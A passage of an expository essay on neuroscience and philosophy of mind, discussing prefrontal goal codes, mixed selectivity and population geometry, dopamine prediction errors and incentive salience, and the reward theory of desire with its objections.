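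Recordings from monkeys make a constant code for the goal plausible. *Localised and stable codes for goal and direction* (Achterberg, Mione et al., 2024) reports the activity of 2,865 neurons in six frontal regions while two macaques used eye movements to cross a grid. The goal was shown only at the start of each trial, and a blocked path sometimes lengthened the route from two steps to four. The researchers used activity just before the last step to find combinations of firing that distinguished the four possible goals, then tested whether the same combinations worked at other times. The combinations worked throughout the trial in the dorsal medial PFC, but not in any of the other five regions. This comes close to meeting the condition for a constant code, though every trial began from the same square, so the monkeys faced less variety than the rats did.

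The most direct challenge to the idea that sustained PFC activity represents goals is that the activity may represent something else. In *Prospective and retrospective representations of saccadic movements in primate prefrontal cortex*, Calangiu, Kollmorgen and colleagues (2025) recorded activity in the dorsolateral PFC of three monkeys that earned rewards by looking at targets. Earlier experiments had usually rewarded the monkey straight after the eye movement. Calangiu and colleagues made it keep looking at the target for another 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, so they could compare activity before and after the movement.

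Calangiu and colleagues could decode the direction of the eye movement best after it was over. The signal lasted through the wait for the reward, and the same decoder worked after eye movements that the monkeys made freely at the start and end of a trial. The signal did not predict where the monkeys would look next and depended little on where they were looking at the time, so the researchers interpret it as a memory of the last movement. Clear planning activity appeared only before the delayed movements that could earn a reward.

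Much of this is compatible with Miller and Cohen's account. If the PFC holds goals when a task demands it, planning activity should be strongest before rewarded movements and weak before idle glances. In most of these tasks, the target's location was also nearly the same as the direction of the movement, so the results concern plans for movements more than goals. Another task by the same experimenters is harder to reconcile with the account. The monkeys had to work out whether the red or the green target was currently rewarded, so the goal was a colour, which could appear on either side. The recorded area represented the chosen colour only weakly.

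The two signals also overlap. Among units that tracked the direction after the movement, about 50% in one monkey and 25% in another had also tracked it beforehand, often with the opposite preference. MindBlog's *Future and previous goals represented by different neuronal population the prefrontal cortex* (2006) summarizes an earlier study by Genovesio and colleagues, in which individual cells rarely reflected both a previous goal and a future one. When cells do respond to both, only the pattern across many of them could distinguish what the animal has done from what it is about to do.

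### Storage without sustained firing

Goals may also last for a while without any special firing. Böhm and Lee mention a 2008 proposal by Mongillo and colleagues that working memory depends on short-lived changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. After a cell has been active, it can briefly have a stronger effect on its neighbours. For example, one group of cells might stand for the café and another for the office kitchen. The connections in each group normally have strength 1, but those in the café group rise to 1.5 after the woman thinks of the café. While she looks for her purse, both groups may be equally quiet, so a decoder that reads firing rates could not detect the goal. If the whole area then receives a brief input of 10 units, the café group responds with 15 and the kitchen group with 10, and the goal can be read from firing rates again.

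Calangiu and colleagues cite evidence that traces of past stimuli in the monkey prefrontal cortex (PFC) can outlast the firing there and reappear as activity on later trials. If goals can be stored this way, the PFC would still represent them, but the representation would not have to stay active throughout the task, contrary to Miller and Cohen's claim.

Silent storage has some difficulties as an explanation of the rat results. The rats' neurons were active during the wait, signalling the starting port, so input passing through strengthened connections should have affected their firing, though perhaps too little to detect. Such strengthening also tends to fade within seconds, but the rats had to remember the goal during the wait and while they returned to the centre and searched for the port. Böhm and Lee tested one version of silent storage, in which the goal alters how pairs of cells fire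 together, and found no sign of it. The other versions also need testing, because silent storage could otherwise be used to explain away any failure to find a goal signal. An experimenter could give the area the same brief pulse during every wait and see whether the response differs according to the goal.

A goal stored only in synapses fails neuroscientists' usual test for explicit information, because it causes no difference in firing that a weighted sum could detect. But failing this test can't be enough to make the goal implicit. The thermostat's register also only holds its number between readings, yet the set point is explicit because a circuit can fetch it in one step. If a uniform pulse reliably brings back the firing pattern for the café, the stored goal is about as easy to fetch and would meet Kirsh's standard.

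Strengthened connections could also guide behaviour without the brain recalling the goal. If they directly linked seeing an open route to turning left, the rat would reach the right place, but no state in its brain would represent that place. The design of Böhm and Lee's maze makes this unlikely, because each goal had nine combinations of start and route, and the brain would have to prepare the right turn for all nine at once. A simpler explanation is that the goal returns as neural activity when the route opens. Böhm and Lee could decode the goal from the neurons at that moment, but by then the rat's head also indicated it.

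## Mixed selectivity and goals coded across populations of neurons

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex (PFC) respond to several things at once. One cell might fire for a certain object only when it is the first of two that a monkey has to remember, and fire more strongly in one task than in another. Cells like this are hard to interpret, but finding only such cells in the PFC would not by itself show that the brain has no explicit goals. A goal might be coded across several cells, much as the thermostat held its set point as the sum of two registers. Whether the brain codes goals this way depends on how neurons combine information and which combinations the rest of the brain uses.

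Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, call a neuron's selectivity pure if its firing depends on only one variable, and mixed if its firing depends on two or more variables that vary independently. The mixing is linear if the firing rate is a weighted sum of the variables and nonlinear if it isn't. A neuron that responds to written praise and to spoken praise, and adds the two responses, mixes linearly. A mouse may be wary of an unfamiliar berry until it smells that berry on another mouse's breath. A neuron that fired only when the mouse had met both the berry and the smell would mix nonlinearly. Tye and colleagues consider pure selectivity an exception in the cortex, common mainly where signals from the senses arrive and where commands to the muscles leave.

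### Three cells and two drinks

Suppose the woman at her desk wants either coffee (g = +1) or tea (g = −1), and is either at the office (c = +1) or at home (c = −1). At the office the coffee is on the left and the tea is on the right, and at home they are reversed, so g × c is +1 when she should turn left and −1 when she should turn right. Three of her neurons respond as follows, where zero means their normal firing rate and negative numbers mean slower firing.

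| Situation | g | c | n₁ = g + c | n₂ = g − c | n₃ = g × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, office | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee, home | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Tea, office | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Tea, home | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

None of these neurons is a goal cell. When n₁ is zero, she may want coffee at home or tea at the office, and n₂ is ambiguous in the same way. But n₁ + n₂ = 2g, so a neuron that adds them with equal weights recovers the goal in every row. Their difference, n₁ − n₂ = 2c, gives the context.

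No weighted sum of n₁ and n₂ can determine which way she should turn, for the same reason that no weighted sum could detect when exactly one of two neurons was firing. But n₃ alone indicates the correct direction.

Neuroscientists describe this difference in terms of dimensionality. Each situation is a point whose coordinates are the cells' firing rates, and the dimensionality is the smallest number of axes needed to locate all the points. With n₁ and n₂ alone, the four situations form a flat square. Adding n₃ lifts two corners and lowers the other two, which turns the square into a three-dimensional tetrahedron. A linear readout divides the space with a straight cut. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer yes or no to four situations. Straight cuts through the square can produce 14 of them, all except the left-right rule and its reverse, while straight cuts through the tetrahedron can produce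 all 16.

This flexibility comes at a cost. Suppose that a downstream neuron learns to distinguish coffee from tea only at the office. There, each of the three cells fires two units faster for coffee, so the natural readout adds them with equal weights:

n₁ + n₂ + n₃ = 2g + (g × c).

The sum is 3 for coffee and −3 for tea at the office, but only 1 and −1 at home, so the readout still works there with a smaller margin. If the population had three cells like n₃, the sum would be 2g + 3(g × c). That gives 5 and −5 at the office, but −1 for coffee and 1 for tea at home, so the downstream neuron would mistake each for the other. A readout that ignored the cells like n₃ would work everywhere, but learning only at the office would not teach the neuron to ignore them. Nonlinear mixing therefore makes it possible to learn almost any rule, but harder to carry a rule over to a new situation.

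A brain also can't mix all its variables at once, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Tye and colleagues propose that brain rhythms and chemicals that adjust neurons' sensitivity select which variables mix at a given moment, so that the same cells can serve different tasks.

### Does the brain need the extra dimensions?

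In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues measured the dimensionality of activity in the lateral PFC of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember their order. In some blocks it then had to release a bar when the same sequence reappeared, and in others it had to pick out the two objects from a set of three by looking at them in the right order. With four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions.

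The researchers estimated the number N of yes-or-no groupings of these situations that a linear readout could produce, and took log₂N as the dimensionality. (By this measure the tetrahedron has 4 dimensions instead of 3, because the readout's threshold counts as an extra one.) After the second object had disappeared, the estimate came close to the maximum of 24, which corresponds to about 16.8 million groupings. A simulated population of cells with pure selectivity stayed below 8. The team had recorded only 237 neurons, and not all at once, so they added artificial cells made by swapping the object labels in real cells' responses. They checked that this procedure did not itself add dimensions, but the highest values are still partly an extrapolation.

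In another analysis, they altered the data so that every neuron's average response was the same in both tasks. By the usual test, no cell then distinguished the tasks, yet a decoder could still identify the monkey's task from the activity of the whole population, particularly late in the trial. This shows that information can remain in the population after it has been removed from the cells' averages. It doesn't show that the information is easy to read, because any weighted sum of the cells also has the same average in both tasks, so no such sum can separate the tasks perfectly.

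In the eye-movement task, the dimensionality was nearly the maximum when the monkeys responded correctly and fell markedly when they made errors. The researchers could still read out both objects as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys apparently hadn't forgotten them. The difference between correct trials and errors remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each cell's response, but vanished when they removed the nonlinear part. They suggest that the nonlinear mixtures help to turn a memory into the correct response. They also point out that influences unrelated to the task easily disturb such mixtures. A lapse of attention might therefore disrupt the mixtures and separately cause the mistake.

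Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found no such link. Two monkeys saw a square, waited three seconds and saw another. If the second square was in the same place as the first, they had to keep their gaze still, and otherwise they had to look at it. The researchers counted a cell as nonlinearly mixed if its preference for certain places depended on whether the square came first or second. In the dorsolateral PFC, 35 of 404 cells (8.7%) qualified, compared with 29 of 654 (4.4%) in the posterior parietal cortex. The average strength of the mixing in the PFC was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors.

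The two results conflict less than they seem to. Dang and colleagues measured the strength of mixing with a ratio that is about 1 when there is no mixing, so it had almost no room to fall on errors. They acknowledge that having few mixed cells and few error trials could have hidden a decline. They also measured single cells, while Rigotti and colleagues measured a property of the population. Still, the monkeys Dang and colleagues studied performed a demanding memory task with little nonlinear mixing of the kind they looked for, which counts against the idea that every complex task requires it. *Emergence of Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training* (Dang, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same laboratory, also found no evidence that nonlinear mixed selectivity predicts performance.

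Other evidence suggests that the arrangement of the points does matter. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes two monkeys that followed a rule equally accurately but otherwise behaved differently, and attributes these differences to the geometry of their dorsolateral PFC activity. With only two animals, however, almost any difference between their brains will correspond to some difference in their behaviour. Mixing could also exist for a reason unrelated to flexibility, since *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes carry information more reliably whatever the task. If so, the brain might use them even where no behaviour depends on a combination of variables.

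### Abstract codes and the effect of learning

The readout that was trained on coffee and tea at the office and then worked at home relied on what neuroscientists call an abstract code. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) define a variable as being in an abstract format if a linear readout of it, fitted to some of an experiment's conditions, still works on conditions left out of the fit. Ordinary decoding is a weaker test, because a readout fitted to all the conditions at once can have weights that happen to suit each of them.

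Bernardi and colleagues found that activity in the hippocampus and PFC was both abstract and high-dimensional, even though nonlinear mixing can make a code less abstract. Several variables passed the test for abstraction, and a linear readout could also recover many other groupings of the conditions. The three cells above show how this is possible. With a single n₃, the four points form a slightly bent square. The bend is large enough for a linear readout to recover which way to turn, but too small to spoil a goal readout that was trained in one place. The geometry also changed with the animals' performance, which is consistent with their relying on it but doesn't establish that they do.

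Animals seem to acquire such codes with practice. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 neurons in the lateral PFC of two macaques, starting with the first session of a new task. A monkey saw a blue or green stimulus and then a square or a diamond. Only two combinations brought a reward, blue then square and green then diamond. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze still. On unrewarded trials, they looked away early more often as they learned.

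At first, a linear readout could recover the colour, the shape and the rewarded combination, and the cells' preferences looked like random mixtures of all three. Several weeks later, the combination was as easy to read as before, but the colour, the shape and the shape's width, which had never mattered, were harder to read. Colour, shape and width give eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the average accuracy across these splits declined. The cells had moved towards a pattern in which most responded only to the combination that predicted the reward.

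In a second experiment, Wójcik and colleagues added a pink and a khaki stimulus that worked the same way as the blue and the green. Early on, a readout fitted to the first pair of colours could not reliably identify which shape rule applied when tested on the second pair. By the end it could, and the same cells distinguished the rules for both pairs. The researchers ran this test before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming, so expectation of reward can't explain the result.

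Dimensionality fell as the monkeys improved, whereas in Rigotti's experiment low dimensionality accompanied mistakes. Wójcik and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Their monkeys were given one complete task on the first day and did only that task for five weeks. In many other experiments, monkeys learn a task in parts or switch between blocks, so information that is irrelevant now may matter later, and it helps to keep all of it decodable. If this is right, whether an experimenter finds cells devoted to a goal may depend on how long the animal has pursued it and how many other uses the animal has had for the same information. A habitual tea drinker might have something close to a cell devoted to tea, while someone choosing an unfamiliar drink from a long menu would not. But the monkeys learned rules about reward while sitting still, so extending the result to goals is a guess.

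### Do orbitofrontal cells fall into classes?

A similar dispute concerns the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), where Padoa-Schioppa and Assad sorted neurons into offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells. One can test this classification by plotting each cell as a point whose coordinates are its sensitivities to the different variables. If the classes are real, the points should form separate clumps, each along one axis. If cells mix the variables freely, the points should form a single cloud, and the classes are just a way of dividing it up.

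The evidence is divided on whether neurons fall into distinct classes. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, cite recordings from rats by Hirokawa and colleagues and from monkeys by Onken and colleagues that support classes. But Blanchard and colleagues and Posani and colleagues found little sign of clustering. At a 2025 conference, Crimmins and colleagues, a group that includes Padoa-Schioppa, a leading defender of the classes, reported that most orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys had mixed selectivity, though the population still showed distinct categories for some variables.

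Livi and colleagues, who also include Padoa-Schioppa, asked how much depends on the answer. Fourteen mice chose between two juices, whose type and amount they could tell from odours on the left and right. A microscope recorded the rise in calcium that accompanies firing in 9,347 neurons of the lateral OFC, of which 2,708 responded to something in the task. In an earlier analysis the same laboratory had assigned each neuron to the one variable that fitted it best. This time they let each response depend on up to seven variables, with coefficients β₁ to β₇, and chose the coefficients to minimize

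(prediction error) + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β₇|).

The second term penalizes every variable that the fit uses, so a variable that helps only a little gets a coefficient of exactly zero. With this method, 48% of the cells encoded one variable, 17% encoded two, 14% three and the rest four or more.

The researchers warn against reading too much into these figures, because the variables in the task were correlated. A mouse usually picks the side with the better offer, for example, so a neuron that tracks the value of the left option will also seem to track choices of the left. The pairs of variables that most often occurred together in one cell were correlated in this way. Noise can bias the count the other way, since a weak second response may not exceed the penalty, making a mixed cell look pure. The recordings therefore can't show whether half of these cells really are specialists.

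The new analysis found the same division of labour between layers of the cortex as the old one. Cells in the upper layers (2 and 3) mainly encoded the value of a particular juice, and cells in the deeper layer 5 mainly encoded the side the mouse chose. A linear classifier given only a cell's responses identified its layer correctly 78% of the time, compared with about 59% for always guessing the larger group. As before, the juice values appeared first, in the upper layers, and the chosen side appeared in layer 5 before it appeared in the upper layers. Livi and colleagues take this order as a sign that the values are compared in layer 5. The new analysis used the same data as the old one, so it shows that the result doesn't depend on sorting cells into classes, but it isn't an independent replication. If the result holds up, a circuit can have an orderly structure even though many of its cells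 encode several variables.

### From missing goal cells to missing goals

None of the five conditions on explicit representation requires a goal to have its own cell, so the absence of goal cells does not by itself show that the brain lacks explicit goals. How strongly their absence counts against explicit goals differs greatly between conditions.

It fails for information. In the example with coffee and tea, if the two drinks and the two places are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about the goal. Knowing n₁ removes half a bit on average, because n₁ settles the goal in two of the four situations and leaves it open in the other two. Knowing n₂ as well removes the rest, so the two cells together specify the goal exactly, although neither does alone.

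The argument also fails on readout, since a downstream neuron can recover the goal by adding n₁ and n₂. It would succeed against a population made up entirely of cells like n₃, because n₃ alone provides no information about the goal. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that experimenters have found little purely linear mixing, so cells exactly like n₁ and n₂ may be rare, but nonlinear cells can also have a linear component that supports the same readout. The task and both objects could be read almost perfectly from the recordings of Rigotti and colleagues before the researchers altered the data.

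Whether the code stays constant has little to do with whether there are goal cells. The weights that recover g from n₁ and n₂ are the same at home and at the office, while a cell that responded only to the goal could still change its code from one task to the next. The test for an abstract code is therefore the right way to check whether the code stays constant. Findings by Wójcik and colleagues suggest that a code may not be abstract at first but become so with practice, so a new goal could be coded less explicitly than a familiar one.

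The absence of goal cells matters more for separate change. To switch the woman's goal from coffee to tea at the office, an experimenter must lower n₁ and n₂ by two units each, which leaves the context signal n₁ − n₂ unchanged. But if n₃ stays at 1, her brain contains the goal of tea, the knowledge that she is at the office, and an instruction to turn left, towards the coffee. So n₃ must change too, falling at the office and rising at home. The fifth condition permits this change in n₃, since the turn depends on the goal. Cruder methods would fail. Silencing n₁ would corrupt both the goal and the context, and an electrode that affected all three cells alike would produce the right pattern at the office but a wrong one at home. A goal cell and a separate context cell would be much easier to target. Mixing makes separate change difficult in practice but not impossible, and the more nonlinear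 the mixing, the harder it gets.

The most serious difficulty is that the brain may not use the readout an experimenter finds. High dimensionality makes this worse. If a linear readout can recover nearly all of the 16.8 million groupings of 24 situations, recovering a particular one is hardly evidence that the brain represents it, since most of those groupings mean nothing to the monkey. The example has the same problem. To reach the right drink, the woman only needs to know which way to turn, and n₃ carries that information. If the neurons that control her legs receive input only from n₃, then n₁ + n₂ records her goal perfectly but plays no part in getting her to the drink.

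Some indirect evidence is consistent with other areas reading these codes. The nonlinear mixtures weaken when monkeys make mistakes, and as monkeys learn a task, the PFC keeps the combination they need and loses much of the rest. Silencing experiments provide causal evidence, but it is coarse. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to decide whether to turn left or right. Switching off a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas impaired their choices, and some cells in these areas fired for only one combination of memory and cue, much as n₃ depends on goal and place together. Silencing a whole area also removes everything else its cells carry, so it can't show that the mice relied on those combinations.

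A sharper experiment would shift the activity of many chosen cells at once, in proportion to their weights in a linear readout of the goal. In the example, that means lowering n₁ and n₂ together and leaving n₃ alone. If the woman then goes for the tea, or asks for it, something in her brain uses the sum. If she still walks to the coffee, the experimenter can read the sum but her brain doesn't use it, at least for walking. The experiment would also need a control push of the same size that raises n₁ and lowers n₂. This changes the signal for where she is but not the sum, so it shouldn't change which drink she asks for.

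## Dopamine, bodily drives and the reward theory of desire

A person can hold a goal in mind without acting on it, as some volunteers do when they neglect an instruction they can recite. Many researchers look for what turns a goal into action deeper in the brain, in the dopamine neurons of the midbrain and in the hypothalamus. Experimenters can switch several of these groups of cells on and off, so they know more about cause and effect here than in most of the cortex. On Schroeder's theory, desires are states of the dopamine system.

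### What dopamine neurons signal

Most dopamine neurons respond to surprises about reward. Their activity closely resembles the reward prediction error in a learning rule that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto devised for computers in the 1980s. The rule gives each situation s a value V(s), an estimate of the reward still to come. When the learner passes from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way, the error is

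δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then adds αδ to V(s), where α sets the speed of learning.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a monkey gets four drops of juice soon afterwards. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. On the first trial the light has no value yet, so the juice produces an error of 4 + 0 − 0 = 4, and the light's value rises to 2. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, because it comes unexpectedly and now has a value of 2, and the juice produces an error of 4 + 0 − 2 = 2.

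| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Second | 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Third | 3 | +3 | +1 |
| After long practice | 4 | +4 | 0 |
| After long practice, juice withheld | 4 | +4 | −4 |

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Schultz, Dayan and Montague found this pattern in macaques in 1997. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired faster for an unexpected reward or for a cue that predicted one. These neurons kept their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and slowed down when it failed to arrive. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the response also grows with the size of the error, though the response to worse-than-expected outcomes is more limited because a firing rate cannot drop below zero.

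Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. If a rat already knows that a tone brings sugar and an experimenter adds a second cue, the rat learns little about the new cue, because it already expects the sugar. When Steinberg and colleagues activated dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the new cue. Other researchers found that inhibiting the neurons affects learning in the way a disappointing reward does.

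Dopamine activity only partly matches the learning rule. Dopamine neurons that send fibres to different regions behave differently, and many do not signal prediction errors. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, climbs as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simple rule predicts no response. A modified rule in which value rises more and more steeply near the goal can produce this climb, but some researchers think the climb reflects motivation instead.

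Even where the rule fits, dopamine firing represents a prediction error rather than a value. Once the monkey has learned the task, the neurons fire at their usual rate both when it gets four expected drops of juice and during an afternoon without juice. Their response to the light equals the light's value only because nothing predicted the light. If a bell always rang a second earlier, the neurons would respond to the bell instead. A readout with fixed weights therefore couldn't recover the juice's value from dopamine firing in all these situations. The rule does require values, but the brain must store them elsewhere, perhaps in the strength of connections in the striatum, where theories of habit also place stored values.

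### "Wanting" and liking

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, proposed that dopamine gives rewards incentive salience, the motivational pull that makes an animal approach a reward or a cue for it. They concluded from a review and a new study of dopamine-depleted rats that dopamine produces neither the pleasure neuroscientists had long attributed to it nor learning about reward. Berridge calls incentive salience "wanting", in quotation marks, and contrasts it with liking.

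Researchers can measure desire and pleasure separately in rats. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when it tastes something pleasant, and gapes when it tastes something nasty. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* summarizes studies in which extra dopamine made rats run more eagerly towards sweets and work harder for food, and blocking dopamine did the opposite. Neither reliably changed the rats' facial reactions. This is a problem for Morillo's theory that desire and pleasure are both activity in dopamine circuits.

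"Wanting" is also narrower than ordinary wanting. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts it with a desire whose goal the person can state. A smoker who has decided to quit, and who no longer enjoys cigarettes, may still feel pulled by the sight of a packet. She "wants" the cigarette in Berridge's sense, even though she wants to stop in the ordinary sense.

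Edmund Rolls thinks the split is less deep. His theory, set out in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, holds that one specification of a goal accounts both for working to get a reward and for the emotion when it comes. He thinks it would be inefficient for genes to specify the two separately. On his reading, "wanting" describes conditioned approach to rewards, which is only one part of motivation. The efficiency argument makes a common origin plausible, but it doesn't explain why a change in dopamine should affect one measure but not the other.

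### Rats that rushed to a cue for disgusting salt

According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's bodily state at the time, as well as on what it has learned. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. Whenever one lever slid into the cage, accompanied by a sound, a tube delivered salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats gaped when they tasted it. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

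One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the signals of a severe lack of sodium, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. Several days later, when their sodium had recovered, the salt lever lost some of its attraction, though they had not tasted the very salty water again.

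A stored value cannot explain this. Every encounter with the salt lever had been unpleasant, so a value learned from those encounters would have kept the rats away until they had tasted the salt in their new state and liked it. The rats had apparently stored a link between the lever and a salty taste, and their brains must have combined this link with the state of the body to work out a new value on the spot. An experimenter who knew every value stored in a rat's brain the day before the injections would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

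Robinson and Berridge describe the computation with a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. The pull of a cue is

r + log κ + γV(s′),

where r is the value the animal has learned, κ is a factor for its present state, and the last term covers later rewards. Suppose r is −3 for the salt lever and nothing follows later. In the normal state κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pull stays at −3. If the lack of sodium raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and the pull becomes +2. Multiplying −3 by a positive factor could never have made it positive, which is a reason to add.

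But if one κ applied to every cue, it would add 5 to all three levers, and the rats would have chased the lever that predicted nothing. The change has to be specific to salt, so something in the brain must register which lever goes with a salty taste. The equation leaves out that step, which is a large part of the explanation.

Another approach starts from the body's needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds to a standard learning model a drive that grows as the body moves away from a set point. In the usual form of such models, reward is the amount by which an event reduces the drive. If the set point is 100 and a rat's sodium is at 90, a mouthful that raises it by 3 cuts the drive from 10 to 7, a reward of +3. At 100, the same mouthful raises the drive from 0 to 3, a reward of −3. Dopamine neurons behave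 in much this way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that their activity dipped below its usual level when rats with normal sodium tasted salt, and peaked when depleted rats tasted it. The model contains an explicit set point, as a digital thermostat does, but the body might keep its sodium steady without any stored number, as the special heater kept its room warm.

The experiment used a small group of rats, and practice with the sugar lever may have made it easier for them to treat a lever as attractive. Over 80% of them also made liking reactions when the salt lever appeared in the new state, so the result doesn't separate "wanting" from liking. In earlier studies of salt need, rats often failed to perform actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted it again. Robinson and Berridge think the distinctive cue explains the difference, because the dopamine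 system can make it attractive directly.

### The reward theory as an argument

Schroeder developed the reward theory of desire in a book of 2004, and again with Nomy Arpaly in 2014. Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. Desires are whatever inner states cause the actions, feelings and thoughts that we associate with desire.
2. In people and other mammals, states of the reward system cause them.
3. So desires are states of the reward system.

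Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, calls the method natural kindism. A philosopher starts from a rough description of what desire does and lets neuroscientists discover what plays that role, much as chemists discovered what water is. Schroeder supports the claim about the reward system by pointing out that the midbrain dopamine neurons and the basal ganglia send signals to the areas that initiate movement, and that voluntary action normally requires dopamine.

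To allow for standing desires, the theory identifies a desire with the way the system is organized, not with a burst of dopamine. A person desires an outcome if her brain is connected in such a way that representing the outcome would contribute to a learning signal. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb, which stays in place when the switch is off. In an example from Arpaly and Schroeder, Juan, a beginner at dancing, steps back correctly and his partner smiles. If the smile triggers a learning signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, the smile counts as a reward, and he presumably desires something it stands for, such as her approval.

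Quinn's man who turns on every radio he meets helps motivate the reward theory. He is disposed to turn radios on, so the dispositional account implies that he wants them on, which seems wrong. The reward theory avoids this implication because it requires more than a disposition to act. But we can change the example so that a radio coming on does trigger his learning signal, though he still doesn't enjoy it or see any point in it. The reward theory then implies that he wants the radios on. Anyone persuaded by Quinn will find this no better, though others may accept it because addicts can crave drugs they no longer like.

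### Objections to the reward theory

The broadest objection is that neuroscience cannot settle what desire is. *The Causal Map and Moral Psychology* (2015) considers three forms of it. Wittgensteinian philosophers hold that behaviour is the primary evidence for what someone wants and overrides any conflicting evidence from the brain. Interpretationists such as Davidson can allow one kind of neural event to be a desire today and a belief tomorrow, if the person's behaviour supports that interpretation. Some functionalists believe that philosophers can work out the role of desire by reflection, leaving neuroscientists only to find what plays that role in the brain.

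The reply is that all these philosophers make claims about causes. Suppose Farhad thinks it best to raise his hand, raises it, and so votes for a strike. Some say the thought was enough to move him, and others say he must already have desired to do what is best. Both sides expect a conscious thought to leave a memory, call up related thoughts and perhaps make him anxious. The neural event behind the thought must therefore have connections that produce these effects, and anatomists can trace them. If such events could move his arm only with the help of some further system, that would be a problem for the first view.

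The reply is persuasive, but it rules out some theories of desire without establishing one. Philosophers have interpreted the same dopamine signal as pleasure, as a change in how far one's desires seem satisfied, and as a judgment about what it is best to do. The choice between these interpretations depends partly on what one already takes desire to be, which the argument's first premise was supposed to establish.

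Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, doubts that the everyday concept of desire will survive. Researchers who study the neural basis of choice work with subjective value, and he thinks their account is unlikely to translate into talk of beliefs and desires. Defenders of the reward theory can reply, following Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, that people have desires as long as something in their brains fills the role of desire, whatever scientists call it. That reply weakens the theory, though, because many scattered states could fill the role together.

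According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the word "reward" is ambiguous in Schroeder's book. Psychologists use it for anything that strengthens the behaviour leading up to it, with or without the animal's awareness. In ordinary speech, a reward is something people earn and expect. Schroeder argues that because learning theory reveals what reward is in the psychologists' sense, it also reveals what people desire. His later book with Arpaly defines reward technically, so the theory can do without this inference, but it then depends more on the claim that the reward system does what desires do.

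Pober accepts that claim but argues that Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the wrong state of the reward system. Marge has never eaten frog legs and expects to hate them, but loves them when she tries them. Homer buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child, and his mouth waters, but he finds it sickly sweet. Because Arpaly and Schroeder's theory ties desire to what the system treats as a reward on receipt, it seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the bar. Defenders can say that Marge wanted food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. That reply is coherent, but Homer bought the bar for some reason, most obviously because he wanted it.

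Timing gives Pober a stronger argument than these intuitions do. A desire has to act before its object arrives, but the system responds to a reward only after it arrives. So Pober identifies desires with the part of the system that predicts reward and responds to cues. Arpaly and Schroeder object that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that this assumes desires can't represent how things will be, which is what they disagree about.

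Whether the prediction of reward is separate from desire matters for judging addicts, whose brains consistently predict more reward from the drug than it brings. If it is separate, as Arpaly and Schroeder think, the faulty prediction may make addicts less responsible for what they do. That excuse fails if the prediction is the desire. The salt experiment complicates Pober's version of that view, because a prediction based only on the rats' past experience would have been negative. Pober can count the rats as wanting salt only if the prediction also reflects their current bodily state.

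### Small triggers, brain-wide effects

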